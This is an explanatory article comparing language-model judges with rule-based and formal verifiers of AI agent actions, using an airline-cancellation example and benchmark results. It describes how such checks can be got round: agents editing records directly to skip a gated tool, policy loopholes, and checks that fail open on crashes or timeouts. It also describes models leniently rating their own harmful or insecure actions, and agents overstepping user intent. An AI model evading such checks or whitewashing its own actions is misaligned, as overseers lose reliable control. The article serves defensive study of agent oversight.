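# Comparing language-model verifiers with rule-based and formal checkers of AI agent actions

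## What an action verifier does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so its output can run a shell command, edit a file or change a record in a company's database. Each step the agent takes that affects the world is an action. An action verifier is any component that inspects a proposed action before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or abstains, meaning it makes no decision. Some verifiers are language models. Others are fixed code, or tools from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and systems. Most verifiers check actions against a policy, which is the written rules the agent must obey, or against a specification, which is those rules written in code or logic.

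The usual alternative to an action verifier is a person who approves each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the approved commands were probably harmless, but it also takes the figure as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

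### Where a verifier sits in the agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which an application sends a language model a conversation and a list of tools. The model returns a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments. The application, not the model, runs the tool and sends back the result. The model then makes another request or finishes. Engineers usually call the program around the model the harness.

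A verifier checks an agent's requested action before it is executed. If the verifier allows the action, the harness runs the tool. If it blocks the action, the harness skips the tool and returns a refusal, often with a reason, in place of the result. The agent can read that refusal and try something else, so a block changes what the agent does next as well as stopping one step.

People who deploy an agent cannot always put a verifier in this position. Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, and the application usually receives the request and its result together. A verifier in the application's harness therefore cannot check those actions before they run.

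Action verifiers also differ from audits in when they run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, distinguishes checks on a whole plan before its first step, checks on each action just before it runs, and checks on the finished record of a task. Only the first two count as action verification here, because a check on the finished record can find damage but cannot prevent it.

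### What each kind of verifier would inspect

In the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024), for example, an agent working for a simulated company talks to a simulated customer, reads and changes a hidden database through tools, and has to follow a written policy. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended it. Its airline has 2,000 reservations, six tools that write to the database and six that only read. Under the airline's policy, the agent may not cancel a reservation once the passenger has flown any part of it. Otherwise it may cancel on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason.

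The cancellation tool enforces none of this. The policy includes the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call such a tool policy-permissive. It may check that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. A forbidden cancellation produces no error message, and the agent may well report that nothing went wrong.

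Suppose, then, that a customer writes that she booked an economy ticket this morning, has changed her plans and wants to cancel. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool with her reservation number. The database has a different story: she booked three days ago, without insurance, and the flight is going ahead. The policy forbids the call. (The case is invented, but the airline tasks include one much like it, with a customer who gives a false booking time.)

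Barres and colleagues divide the state of such a system into the databases and the history of messages, actions and results. The kinds of verifier differ a good deal in which of these two parts they use.

In self-verification, the model that proposed the action also checks it, either in the same conversation or in a fresh context. The check can use the policy text, the customer's claim and any records the agent has already looked up. If the agent never opened the reservation, the check relies on the customer's word for what it contains.

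An LLM judge is a separate call to a language model, either the agent's own model or a different one, that decides whether to approve the proposed action. Its designer chooses what information it receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but neither the agent's own prose nor the results of its tools, so that persuasive text from either source cannot influence the verdict. At the airline, a judge with those inputs would see the words "this morning" but have no booking record to check them against. If it also received the record, it could make the comparison, but might get it wrong.

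A rule-based checker, or gate, is fixed code that tests the action and the current state against explicit conditions without calling a model. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the database state and returns "allow" or "reject". For the cancellation, it reads the booking time, the cabin, the insurance and the flight's status, and doesn't use the customer's claim. Programmers can write such rules by hand, or a language model can draft them once in advance from the written policy, as in *NOMOS* (2026). Coding agents use simpler versions. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code gives the example of a short script that compares the path of every proposed edit with a list of protected files and blocks any match.

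A formal checker is a solver, model checker or program verifier that tests an action or a plan against a specification in logic. The airline's clause would look roughly like this:

*permitted = not flown AND (booked within 24 hours OR cancelled by the airline OR business class OR (insured AND reason covered))*

For a single call with every fact on record, a solver gives the same verdict as a correctly written rule. A solver can also answer questions about many actions at once. Read literally, the airline's policy lets a customer with an unflown economy ticket pay for an upgrade to business class, and it lets the agent cancel business tickets. A checker that examines one call at a time passes both steps, but a model checker that explores sequences of calls could report that together they get around the cancellation rule.

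Hybrid verifiers run these components in sequence, and the order varies. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a rule engine runs first and an LLM judge reviews every action that the rules do not block. Claude Code's auto mode uses its fixed rules mainly to approve actions rather than block them. The rules allow file reads and edits inside the project directory, and the judge reviews the rest.

### Three questions a verifier may answer

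"Is this action all right?" runs together at least three questions, and much confusion in comparisons of verifiers comes from not separating them.

One question is whether the action is well formed and executable, for example whether the tool exists, the arguments have the right types, and there is a reservation with the given number. Fixed code can settle this completely, and the tool itself often does so already, so an added check may gain little. When Reddy and colleagues ran such a gate on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, none of 200 entries triggered it.

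The choice between kinds of verifier matters most when checking whether the action obeys the policy, and it depends largely on the clause. A clause is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from recorded facts, without interpretation. Three of the airline's four grounds for cancellation are decidable. The fourth, insurance, is only partly decidable, because the insurance is on record but the reason for cancelling appears only in what the customer said. The insurance covers "health or weather reasons", so something has to determine whether a sister's operation is a health reason. The airline's policy also requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. Whether the agent did so can be checked in the conversation but not in any booking record. A gate or solver can handle such clauses only if the harness turns them into recorded fields,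 for instance with a confirmation button, or if a language model reads the conversation and supplies the missing value, which makes the verdict only as reliable as the model's reading.

The remaining question is whether the action is what the user wanted. An agent can make a valid cancellation that policy allows and still cancel the wrong one of a customer's two trips. In one incident from Anthropic's own log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only local copies. Deleting a job or a branch is often acceptable, so detecting these errors requires comparing the action with the user's vague request, and only a language model or a person can interpret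 such a request.

Fixed rules can sometimes substitute for checking intent. For example, one of Reddy and colleagues' gates blocks an agent from writing to any record it has not read in the current session, which should stop some blind guesses. A formal checker can also enforce intent, but someone must first do the hard work of expressing that intent in logic.

What the user wants can also differ from what the policy allows. The customer in the example wants her cancellation, so a verifier that checked only intent would allow it. A judge that blocks a compliant action the user doesn't want is useful, but any test that labels actions by policy alone counts the block as a false alarm.

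### Blocks, misses and false alarms

Once every proposed action is labeled as either a violation or permissible, each of a verifier's verdicts falls into one of four cells. The table uses invented numbers, with 100 violations among 10,000 proposed actions.

| | Violations | Permissible actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 (true blocks) | 99 (false alarms) | 189 |
| Allowed | 10 (misses) | 9,801 (correctly allowed) | 9,811 |
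| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of permissible actions that the verifier blocks, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of violations that it lets through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, which is 90% here. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were violations, here 90 of 189, or 48%. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are violations, here 1%.

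A miss rate that leaves out abstentions gives little information about how a system behaves, so the table needs a rule for counting them. Suppose that the verifier abstains on 500 of the 10,000 actions, 20 of them violations, and keeps the same two error rates on the rest. If the harness treats an abstention as "allow", recall over all 100 violations falls to 72%. If it treats an abstention as "block", recall is 92%, but the false alarm rate rises from 1% to almost 6%. Sending the 500 actions to a person avoids both results but causes 500 interruptions. Reddy and colleagues' harness treats a crashed gate as "allow" and lets the original call through.

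The labels used to count a verifier's errors can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by comparing each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a refusal as false if the reference made that same call. By this standard, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals and a baggage gate in only 2 of 42, a precision of 5%. The baggage result shows that fixed code can be consistently wrong. But a reference solution doesn't always show whether the policy allowed a call when the agent made it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a task in which the reference upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes its flights. The agent asked for the flight change first, while the policy still forbade it, and the gate refused. Reddy and colleagues' standard would count that correct refusal as false, because the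 reference makes the same call after the upgrade.

An audit of refusals also cannot yield a miss rate, because it leaves out the actions the gate allowed. It may also count one mistake several times. Reddy and colleagues' gates refused 132 calls in 83 of 250 trials, and on one task the agent kept running into the same refusal. Such repeats alone can make rates per action differ from rates per task.

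### Why accuracy cannot rank verifiers

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The verifier in the table gets 90 + 9,801 of its 10,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 98.9%. A verifier that allows every action would score slightly higher, with 9,900 correct verdicts (99.0%), even though it would stop no violations and the one in the table stops nine in ten.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Compared with allowing everything, a verifier gains one correct verdict for each true block and loses one for each false alarm. It comes out ahead on accuracy only when true blocks outnumber false alarms, in other words when its precision is above 50%. And precision depends heavily on how common violations are. With base rate p, recall r and false alarm rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

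precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, the second term in the denominator exceeds the first unless f is even smaller. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculated the effect for software that monitors computer logs for break-ins, assuming a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector with 100% recall needed a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70% recall and the same false alarm rate, about 58% of alarms were real. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% were real, even with 100% recall.

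The same effect appears when the verifier from the table keeps its 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate while the base rate changes:

| Base rate | True blocks per 10,000 actions | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of allowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 90.9% | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
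| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Benchmarks tend to sit near the top of this table because a test in which agents hardly ever break the rules can show little about how well a verifier catches violations. In the airline tests of *NOMOS*, an LLM verifier refused 173 of the 347 state-changing calls that it ruled on. Those refusals include any false alarms and repeated attempts, so they do not give the base rate, but refusals would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use. Precision and accuracy from such a test should not be assumed to hold in deployment. The false alarm rate and the miss rate are more likely to hold, since neither is calculated from the base rate, although both still depend on which actions the test includes.

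Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore a detector if most of its alarms were false. An action verifier blocks actions automatically, so it doesn't depend on a person believing its alarms. A false alarm may only make the agent try again, but if the blocked action was the only way to finish the task, the agent will fail.

Comparing verifiers requires both the false alarm rate and the miss rate at a given setting, which together make up the operating point. On the internal benchmark in *AgentTrust*, adding the LLM judge to the rules cut the miss rate from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. The judge reviews only actions the rules have allowed, so it can add blocks but never remove one. The hybrid was therefore unlikely to improve both rates, although the paper records an initial expectation that it would be better across the board. On 10,000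 actions with 100 violations, the rules alone would miss about 5 violations and raise about 228 false alarms, while the hybrid would miss about 1 and raise 891. Their accuracies would be 97.7% and 91.1%, compared with 99.0% for allowing everything. Ranking by accuracy would thus put allowing everything first and the hybrid last, even though the hybrid misses the fewest violations.

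## How rule-based and formal checkers decide, and what they guarantee

The main argument for a rule-based or formal checker is that its verdicts are predictable, and designers can sometimes prove that no forbidden action will get past it. What such a proof covers depends on how the checker reaches its verdict. One clause, simpler than the airline's real rule, is enough to compare the methods: *cancel only after the user has confirmed, and only if the fare is refundable*.

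### Conditions written in code

For the example clause, a programmer might write this gate:

```
def gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW
    r = args["reservation_id"]
    if r in state.confirmed and state.fare[r].refundable:
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT
```

The same inputs always produce the same verdict, and a reviewer can read the condition directly. But this code could fail unnoticed in two places. First, refundability depends on the record's current state, while confirmation happened earlier, so the harness has to keep a list of confirmed reservations and add to it when the user agrees. Second, the opening test allows every call to any other tool. If the airline later adds a tool that cancels several bookings at once, the gate will allow calls to it until someone writes a rule for it.

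Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more predicates) and an enforcement (what happens if the predicates are all true). The predicates therefore describe the violation, not the permitted case. The language can negate a single predicate and join predicates with "and", but it has no "or". A cancellation breaks the example clause if either condition fails, so the clause becomes two rules:

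```
rule @ask_first
trigger cancel_reservation
check !user_has_confirmed
enforce user_inspection
end

rule @refundable_only
trigger cancel_reservation
check !fare_is_refundable
enforce stop
end
```

The enforcement `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed, so the first rule obtains the missing confirmation. A gate that can only allow or reject cannot do this. A rule can instead run a predefined action, or have a language model examine the situation and choose the next step. With the last option, the final verdict is no longer rule-based.

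Most of the difficulty is in defining the predicates. AgentSpec's example predicate `is_destructive_cmd` is true for commands such as `rm`, and a rule that uses it can catch only the destructive commands its programmer thought of. Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions by code agents and all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks, with an overhead of milliseconds. The predicates presumably didn't cover the unsafe code that still ran.

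### Temporal logic and automata

The word "after" in the example clause is about order, and temporal logic is a notation for order. It adds operators such as G ("at every step") and W ("unless and until") to ordinary logic. For one reservation, the clause becomes:

*(¬cancel W confirmed) ∧ G(cancel → refundable)*

The left half forbids any cancellation until a confirmation has occurred, and the right half requires a refundable fare at every cancellation. Software can translate a formula like this into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as events arrive. The example needs only two working states:

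| Current state | Customer confirms | Agent proposes to cancel a refundable fare | Agent proposes to cancel a non-refundable fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation yet | move to "confirmed" | block | block |
| Confirmed | no change | allow | block |

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a checker of this kind for robots controlled by a language model. It combines all the constraints into one automaton and, before each step, works out which state the proposed action would lead to. It blocks the action if no later steps could take the automaton from there to an accepting state, where all the constraints are satisfied. The robot may stop only when the automaton is in an accepting state. A language model explains each block to the robot's planner but does not help decide what to block.

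The choice of operator can change what counts as a violation. Yang and colleagues translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with the more common operator U ("until"). Standard U also requires the second event to happen eventually, so a robot that left both the pie and the fish alone would violate the formula even though it had obeyed the instruction. If the airline clause used U, it would be violated whenever a customer asked about baggage and then left, because there was no confirmation.

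This kind of temporal logic also has no variables, so if a customer has two trips, the checker needs a copy of the automaton for each. Otherwise, her "yes" to cancelling one trip would also allow the agent to cancel the other. Both of the larger systems below instead use first-order logic, which can express "for every cancellation there is an earlier confirmation of the same reservation".

### Solver queries, and Agent-C

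An SMT solver is a program that takes a set of logical statements and searches for values that make them all true together. It returns "sat" if such values exist, "unsat" if it can prove that none do, and "unknown" if it gives up. To check an action, the harness can give the solver the recorded facts, the proposed call and the negation of the policy. For the example, the negated policy is:

*cancel(r) ∧ (¬confirmed(r) ∨ ¬refundable(r))*

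If the customer has confirmed and the fare is refundable, these statements contradict each other, so the solver returns "unsat" and the harness allows the call. If the fare is non-refundable, the solver returns "sat" and the harness blocks it. The method also gives a safe result when a fact is missing. If the fare type isn't on record, the solver can treat the fare as non-refundable, so it finds a violation and returns "sat". The Python gate might crash on the same missing entry, and some harnesses let a call through when the gate crashes.

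Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reverses this query. It gives the solver the record of calls so far, the proposed call and the un-negated policy, and allows the call only if the answer is "sat". It checks whether some continuation could still satisfy the policy, because some rules concern the future. If an agent must close every file it opens, for example, the record violates that rule while any file is open, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. A missing fact now favors approval, because the solver can assign it any value that makes the policy true. The continuation also only has to be logically possible. The solver has no model of what the tools can actually do, so Agent-C may let the agent open a file that a fault will later prevent it from closing.

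In Agent-C's specification language, the example clause would look roughly like this:

```
before(cancel_reservation(id=r), True,
       action_confirmed(id=q),
       q == r && state(refundable(r)) == true)
```

Before the agent cancels any reservation *r*, the record must contain a call to a confirmation tool for *r*, and *r* must be refundable. The tool's developer supplies the `state(...)` part, a read-only lookup that Agent-C runs when the agent proposes the call.

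Agent-C does its checking while the language model is still producing the call:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and makes the model regenerate any that fail.
2. Agent-C runs the lookups that the specification needs for that tool.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record, translates the record and the specification into first-order logic, and passes both to the solver Z3.
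4. If Z3 returns "sat", the harness runs the call. Otherwise Agent-C rewinds the model's output to the start of the call and has it try again.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

Rewinding requires access to the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens. Commercial providers do not expose all of these, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 36.5% of retail tasks with this method and 42.1% with rewinding.

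Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the specification and Agent-C releases a call, the record still satisfies it with that call added. The proof is short because the algorithm has only one path that releases a model's call, and it requires a "sat" answer. The corresponding theorem for whole sessions excludes those that end in an error state. If an agent stops with a file still open, Agent-C can mark the session as an error, but it cannot make the agent close the file.

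They tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*. The table gives their results for the open model Qwen3-32B, averaged over three trials. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the specified policies, and utility is the share it completed without breaking any. DynaGuard is an eight-billion-parameter LLM judge that reads the policy in English.

| Checker | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility | Seconds per task |
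|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 |

Agent-C added 44% to the running time. Most of that probably comes from the extra text the model generates after a rejection, since AgentSpec also added 76 seconds even though its checks take milliseconds. Stronger models had less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already conformed in 93% of retail tasks without a checker, and Agent-C raised its utility on those tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%. On 17 retail tasks in which a simulated user tried to get the agent to break the rules, the same model carried out the harmful request in 29% of cases without a checker and in none with Agent-C.

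A rule engine has no randomness, so AgentSpec's misses in this table come from conditions that its rules left out or could not express. Agent-C's developers wrote those rules, and custom predicates could presumably have looked up the same booking records that Agent-C consulted. AgentSpec's lower conformance therefore does not show that rules are less reliable than solvers.

### Proving a whole plan, and Soteria

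The methods so far examine one call at a time, with the earlier calls as context. A program verifier can instead examine a plan before any of it runs. It treats the policy as a precondition, a statement that must be true whenever the plan reaches a given call. For the example:

*precondition of cancel(r): confirmed(r) ∧ refundable(r)*

Suppose the agent plans to look up the reservation and cancel it if the fare is refundable. At the cancellation step, the verifier has established that the lookup succeeded and that the plan took the "refundable" branch. Those facts do not imply that the customer confirmed, so the proof fails. If the agent adds a step that asks the customer to confirm, and cancels only if the answer is yes, the proof succeeds for every possible reservation and answer.

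A gate would also have stopped the faulty plan, but only when the agent reached the cancellation, perhaps after it had booked a replacement flight. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives this delay as the main reason its system, Soteria, checks plans in advance.

A language model first drafts two kinds of specification from the written policy and the tools' documentation, and a person corrects them. A tool contract states what must be true before a tool is called and what will be true afterward. A policy specification is a first-order formula over the sequence of calls. For each task, a language model then writes a plan in a restricted programming language. The plan is a graph that cannot contain loops. Its nodes are stages of the work, and its edges are tool calls, with conditions that determine which edge the agent may take.

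Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, an automated program verifier, which attempts three kinds of proof.

For tool contracts, Dafny has to show at each call that the facts known at that stage, *Σ(s)*, and the branch condition, *g*, together imply the tool's precondition, *P*. In symbols, this is *Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P*.

To establish progress, the checker has to verify that every stage of a plan is reachable and that the branch conditions for leaving each stage cover every case. A plan that handles "yes" and "no" but not an unclear reply would fail because the agent could get stuck.

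To check policy compliance, Soteria adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof: a step counter, a log of each relevant call with its arguments and result, and a record of which results each value came from. A policy such as "a confirmation comes before each cancellation" then becomes a statement about step numbers in the logs, which Dafny has to prove for every path to the end of the plan.

When a proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. Standard procedures such as cancellation can be sub-plans that Soteria verifies separately. A larger plan then relies only on a sub-plan's contract, much as it relies on a tool's. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

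Verifying a plan doesn't guarantee that the language model will follow it. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps, but the agent can still call other tools, so a separate monitor checks each call against the specifications just before it runs. The monitor is a rule-based checker that compares values across the recorded calls, without using a solver.

This gate, the monitor, raised conformance to 100%. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues measured 74% conformance with an unverified plan, 80% after adding proofs, 80% after adding sub-plans and 100% after adding the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54%, 56%, 58% and 100%. They did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so the experiment does not measure how much the Dafny proofs contribute once the monitor is in place.

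In tests of four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, Soteria had no violations of its specifications. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Those results come from single runs. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a lower limit of three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

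Planning is the expensive part of using Soteria. With Opus 4.6, the same agent cost an average of $0.80 per airline task with Soteria and $0.32 without a checker, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, a set of longer office and programming tasks that need only one plan each, the agent cost $0.43 per task with Soteria and $0.97 without a checker. Median planning time was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and the monitor's own checks took negligible time.

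### Soundness, completeness and "unknown"

A checker is sound if every action it allows satisfies the specification. It is complete if it allows every action that satisfies the specification. If actions are labeled by whether they satisfy the specification, soundness corresponds to a miss rate of zero and completeness to a false alarm rate of zero.

A gate that evaluates a condition on one call, with every fact on record, can easily be both sound and complete. The trade-off appears when a checker reasons about runs that have not happened yet. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), a paper from a one-author consultancy, describes an analysis of the scripts that come with an agent's add-on "skills". Without running a script, the analyzer computes a set of effects that is certain to contain everything the script could do, and compares that set with the permissions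 the skill declares. The analysis is sound but incomplete. If it cannot tell which folder a delete command will act on, it has to assume any folder, so it may reject a script that only ever deletes temporary files.

Limiting the length of the runs also keeps the work manageable. Metere calculates that ten declared permissions and at most eight calls give about 210 million sequences, all of which a computer can examine. Such a search would find a two-step loophole like upgrading a ticket in order to cancel it, but it gives no guarantee about violations that need nine or more calls. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their 38 studies that was sound, complete and scalable, preserved the meaning of the original requirements, and left the agent able to do its work.

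Solvers and verifiers can also fail to reach an answer. First-order logic is undecidable in general, so no procedure can settle every formula, and even a solvable query may take too long. The harness then has to convert "unknown" into a verdict. Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes and discards any call for which it does not get "sat". This keeps the system sound but may cause false alarms. If the solver instead looks for a violation, "sat" means block, and the rule "block if sat, otherwise allow" lets every timeout through.

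Soteria gives Dafny ten seconds per stage of the plan. If some specifications remain unproved after the last retry, the agent goes ahead with the best partly verified plan, and the monitor checks its calls. This works for rules about what must come before a call, but less well for steps required afterwards, such as reading a file back after writing it, because without a completed proof Soteria can detect a missed step only when the task ends.

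### How a proof can hold while the policy is broken

Suppose an agent's verified plan for the example clause is to look up the fare, ask the customer, and cancel if she says yes. Even though the proof is correct, a forbidden cancellation can still happen in at least four ways.

A proof can be valid even if the specification is wrong. If the specification requires some confirmation before each cancellation, but its author forgot to require the same reservation number in both, a customer could agree to cancel her trip to Paris and the agent could cancel her trip to Rome without violating the specification.

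The facts given to the solver may be false or out of date. In Agent-C's tests, confirmation enters the record through a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the researchers added to the benchmark. An entry from that tool shows that the agent called it, not that the customer agreed. If the customer wrote "yes" to a different question and the agent took it as consent, the solver would receive a false fact and approve the call. Kamath and colleagues also assume that nothing else changes the tools' data during a session, but at a real airline an employee might change the fare between the check and the cancellation. Yang and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the state, which they could read from the simulator in their simulated household.

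The model of a tool may be inaccurate. For example, a contract might state that the cancellation tool cancels one reservation, when it also cancels a linked return flight. Soteria compares each result with the contract and aborts the task if they disagree, but the tool has already run by then. If the contract doesn't mention linked flights, this comparison can't detect the extra cancellation.

Finally, some calls may bypass the checker. Metere's only structural assumption about the surrounding software is that it can intercept every tool call before the call takes effect. An agent with a command line and access to the database could change the reservation's status to "cancelled" without using the cancellation tool, so a rule about that tool would never run.

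Better logic or a more careful reading of the policy could solve only the first of these problems. The others depend on ordinary engineering around the checker, which the published proofs assume works correctly.

### What "100% conformance" measures

Agent-C and Soteria both report 100% conformance in every test. Soteria's figure is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the formulas that the monitor enforces. The same formulas are used to block violations and to count them, so a working monitor is almost guaranteed to score 100%. The result is useful evidence that the software has no serious bugs and that no tool call in the tests bypassed it, but it does not measure compliance with the airline's written policy.

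The 24 airline formulas that He and colleagues print differ from that policy in several places. The policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. None of the formulas mentions confirmation, because the method covers only rules that can be enforced from the sequence of tool calls, and the customer's reply is in the conversation. The policy accepts insurance as a ground for cancelling only if it covers the customer's reason, but the formula accepts any insured reservation. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula allows either amount regardless of what happened, so an agent could pay the higher rate for a delay and still conform.

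The cancellation formula also requires only that some earlier lookup showed a business-class ticket. An agent could look up a business-class ticket, downgrade it to economy and then cancel it, and the old lookup would still satisfy the formula.

A formula can also be stricter than the written policy. One requires the agent to call a particular tool before cancelling a trip, to check that no flight has departed. An agent that skipped this call would violate the specification even if the whole trip was still months away. Some of the violations behind the baselines' lower scores may therefore be cancellations that the written policy allows. He and colleagues also say that they corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing their results, so the formulas were not final before the experiment.

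The benchmark's own scoring is a partial outside check because it measures whether the agent completed the task and does not use Soteria's formulas. By that measure, Soteria failed 12% of airline tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% of retail tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, despite perfect conformance in both cases. Many of those failures may be unfinished work rather than broken rules, but the two scores do not show which. An agent that made no tool calls would also conform on every airline task, since each of the 24 formulas is a condition on the calls an agent makes.

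## How language models check actions, and whether they catch their own mistakes

A language model can check an action against a policy written in ordinary English, so nobody has to write a specification first. It can also read the conversation to see whether the customer agreed to the action. But its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. How often it repeats the agent's mistakes depends partly on how much the two have in common.

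### From the agent's own conversation to a separate guard

The simplest design keeps the check inside the agent's conversation. Before running an action, the harness prompts the agent to judge how risky or correct the action is and reply with a score or a verdict. The model still has everything it used to choose the action, usually including its own earlier text. This check adds little computation because the provider can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation.

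A designer can instead give the action to the same model in a fresh context, perhaps with the user's request and the policy. This removes the reasoning that led to the action, but may also remove facts needed to check it.

A different model can do the same job with the same inputs. *AgentLTL* (2026) mentions one such system, Reinforced Agent, in which a reviewer model vets the agent's tool calls.

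Some verifiers are models trained specifically as guards. Llama Guard, for example, reads a model's input or output and classifies it by categories of harmful content. DynaGuard, the judge in the Agent-C tests, uses a written policy instead of these categories.

The most elaborate designs make the model work through a procedure and use tools. In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a verifier that receives the safety rules, a description of the agent, the agent's input, and a log of its reasoning and proposed action. A language model writes a plan for the check and then turns the plan into Python code, using similar past cases as examples. An ordinary interpreter runs the code, which returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If the code crashes, the model can read the error message and try to fix the code up to three times. The final comparison is therefore exact, as it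 is in a gate, but a language model writes a new program for every check and can make mistakes in it.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) keeps the rules fixed and uses the model to find the facts. It groups the rules for an action into a "rule circuit", retrieves similar past checks from memory, and writes a step-by-step plan for deciding whether each predicate is true. For the cancellation clause, the steps might be to look up whether the fare is refundable and have a model read the conversation to see whether the customer confirmed.

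### Why an error can hide from the model that made it

Suppose a customer writes "yes, that's my reservation", and the agent treats this as consent to cancel. If the harness then prompts the agent to check whether the customer agreed, the agent may well misread the message the same way and miss its mistake.

If a model misses its own errors more often than other agents' errors, using it to check itself can let many more errors through. For example, an agent might err on 10% of its actions. If the verifier misses 20% of those errors, 2% of actions are errors that get through. If it misses 70% because the errors are its own, the share rises to 7%. Over 10,000 actions, that is 700 undetected errors instead of 200. A developer who tested the verifier only on other agents' errors would have measured the 20% miss rate and expected 200.

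Researchers have tested two possible reasons a model might miss its own mistakes. The model may lack some knowledge or misunderstand a rule, in which case checking the action in a fresh context won't help. Or the conversation itself may make the model more lenient, because the action appears there as something it has already decided.

### Tests of models rating their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the same action when it appeared in different places. In the baseline, a model rated an action presented in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it rated the action in the same reply that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

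For code, models tried to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-Bench and rated their own fixes. The projects' tests then showed which fixes worked. The ratings' AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen working fix is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken fixes, which are the ones a verifier needs to catch.

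The bias also affected approvals. In one test, comments hidden in the code had led the model to write an insecure fix. The model was five times as likely to approve the fix when it appeared in the model's own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

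AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the models used the in-conversation format to rate another model's code, so a test on a fixed set of other models' actions would have missed the problem. Giving one model more room to reason had no consistent effect. The tests were short and fairly artificial, and Khullar and colleagues did not study long tasks with many turns.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, in reasoning problems, models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from outside. The benchmark's measure of this gap, the "blind spot", averaged 64.5%.

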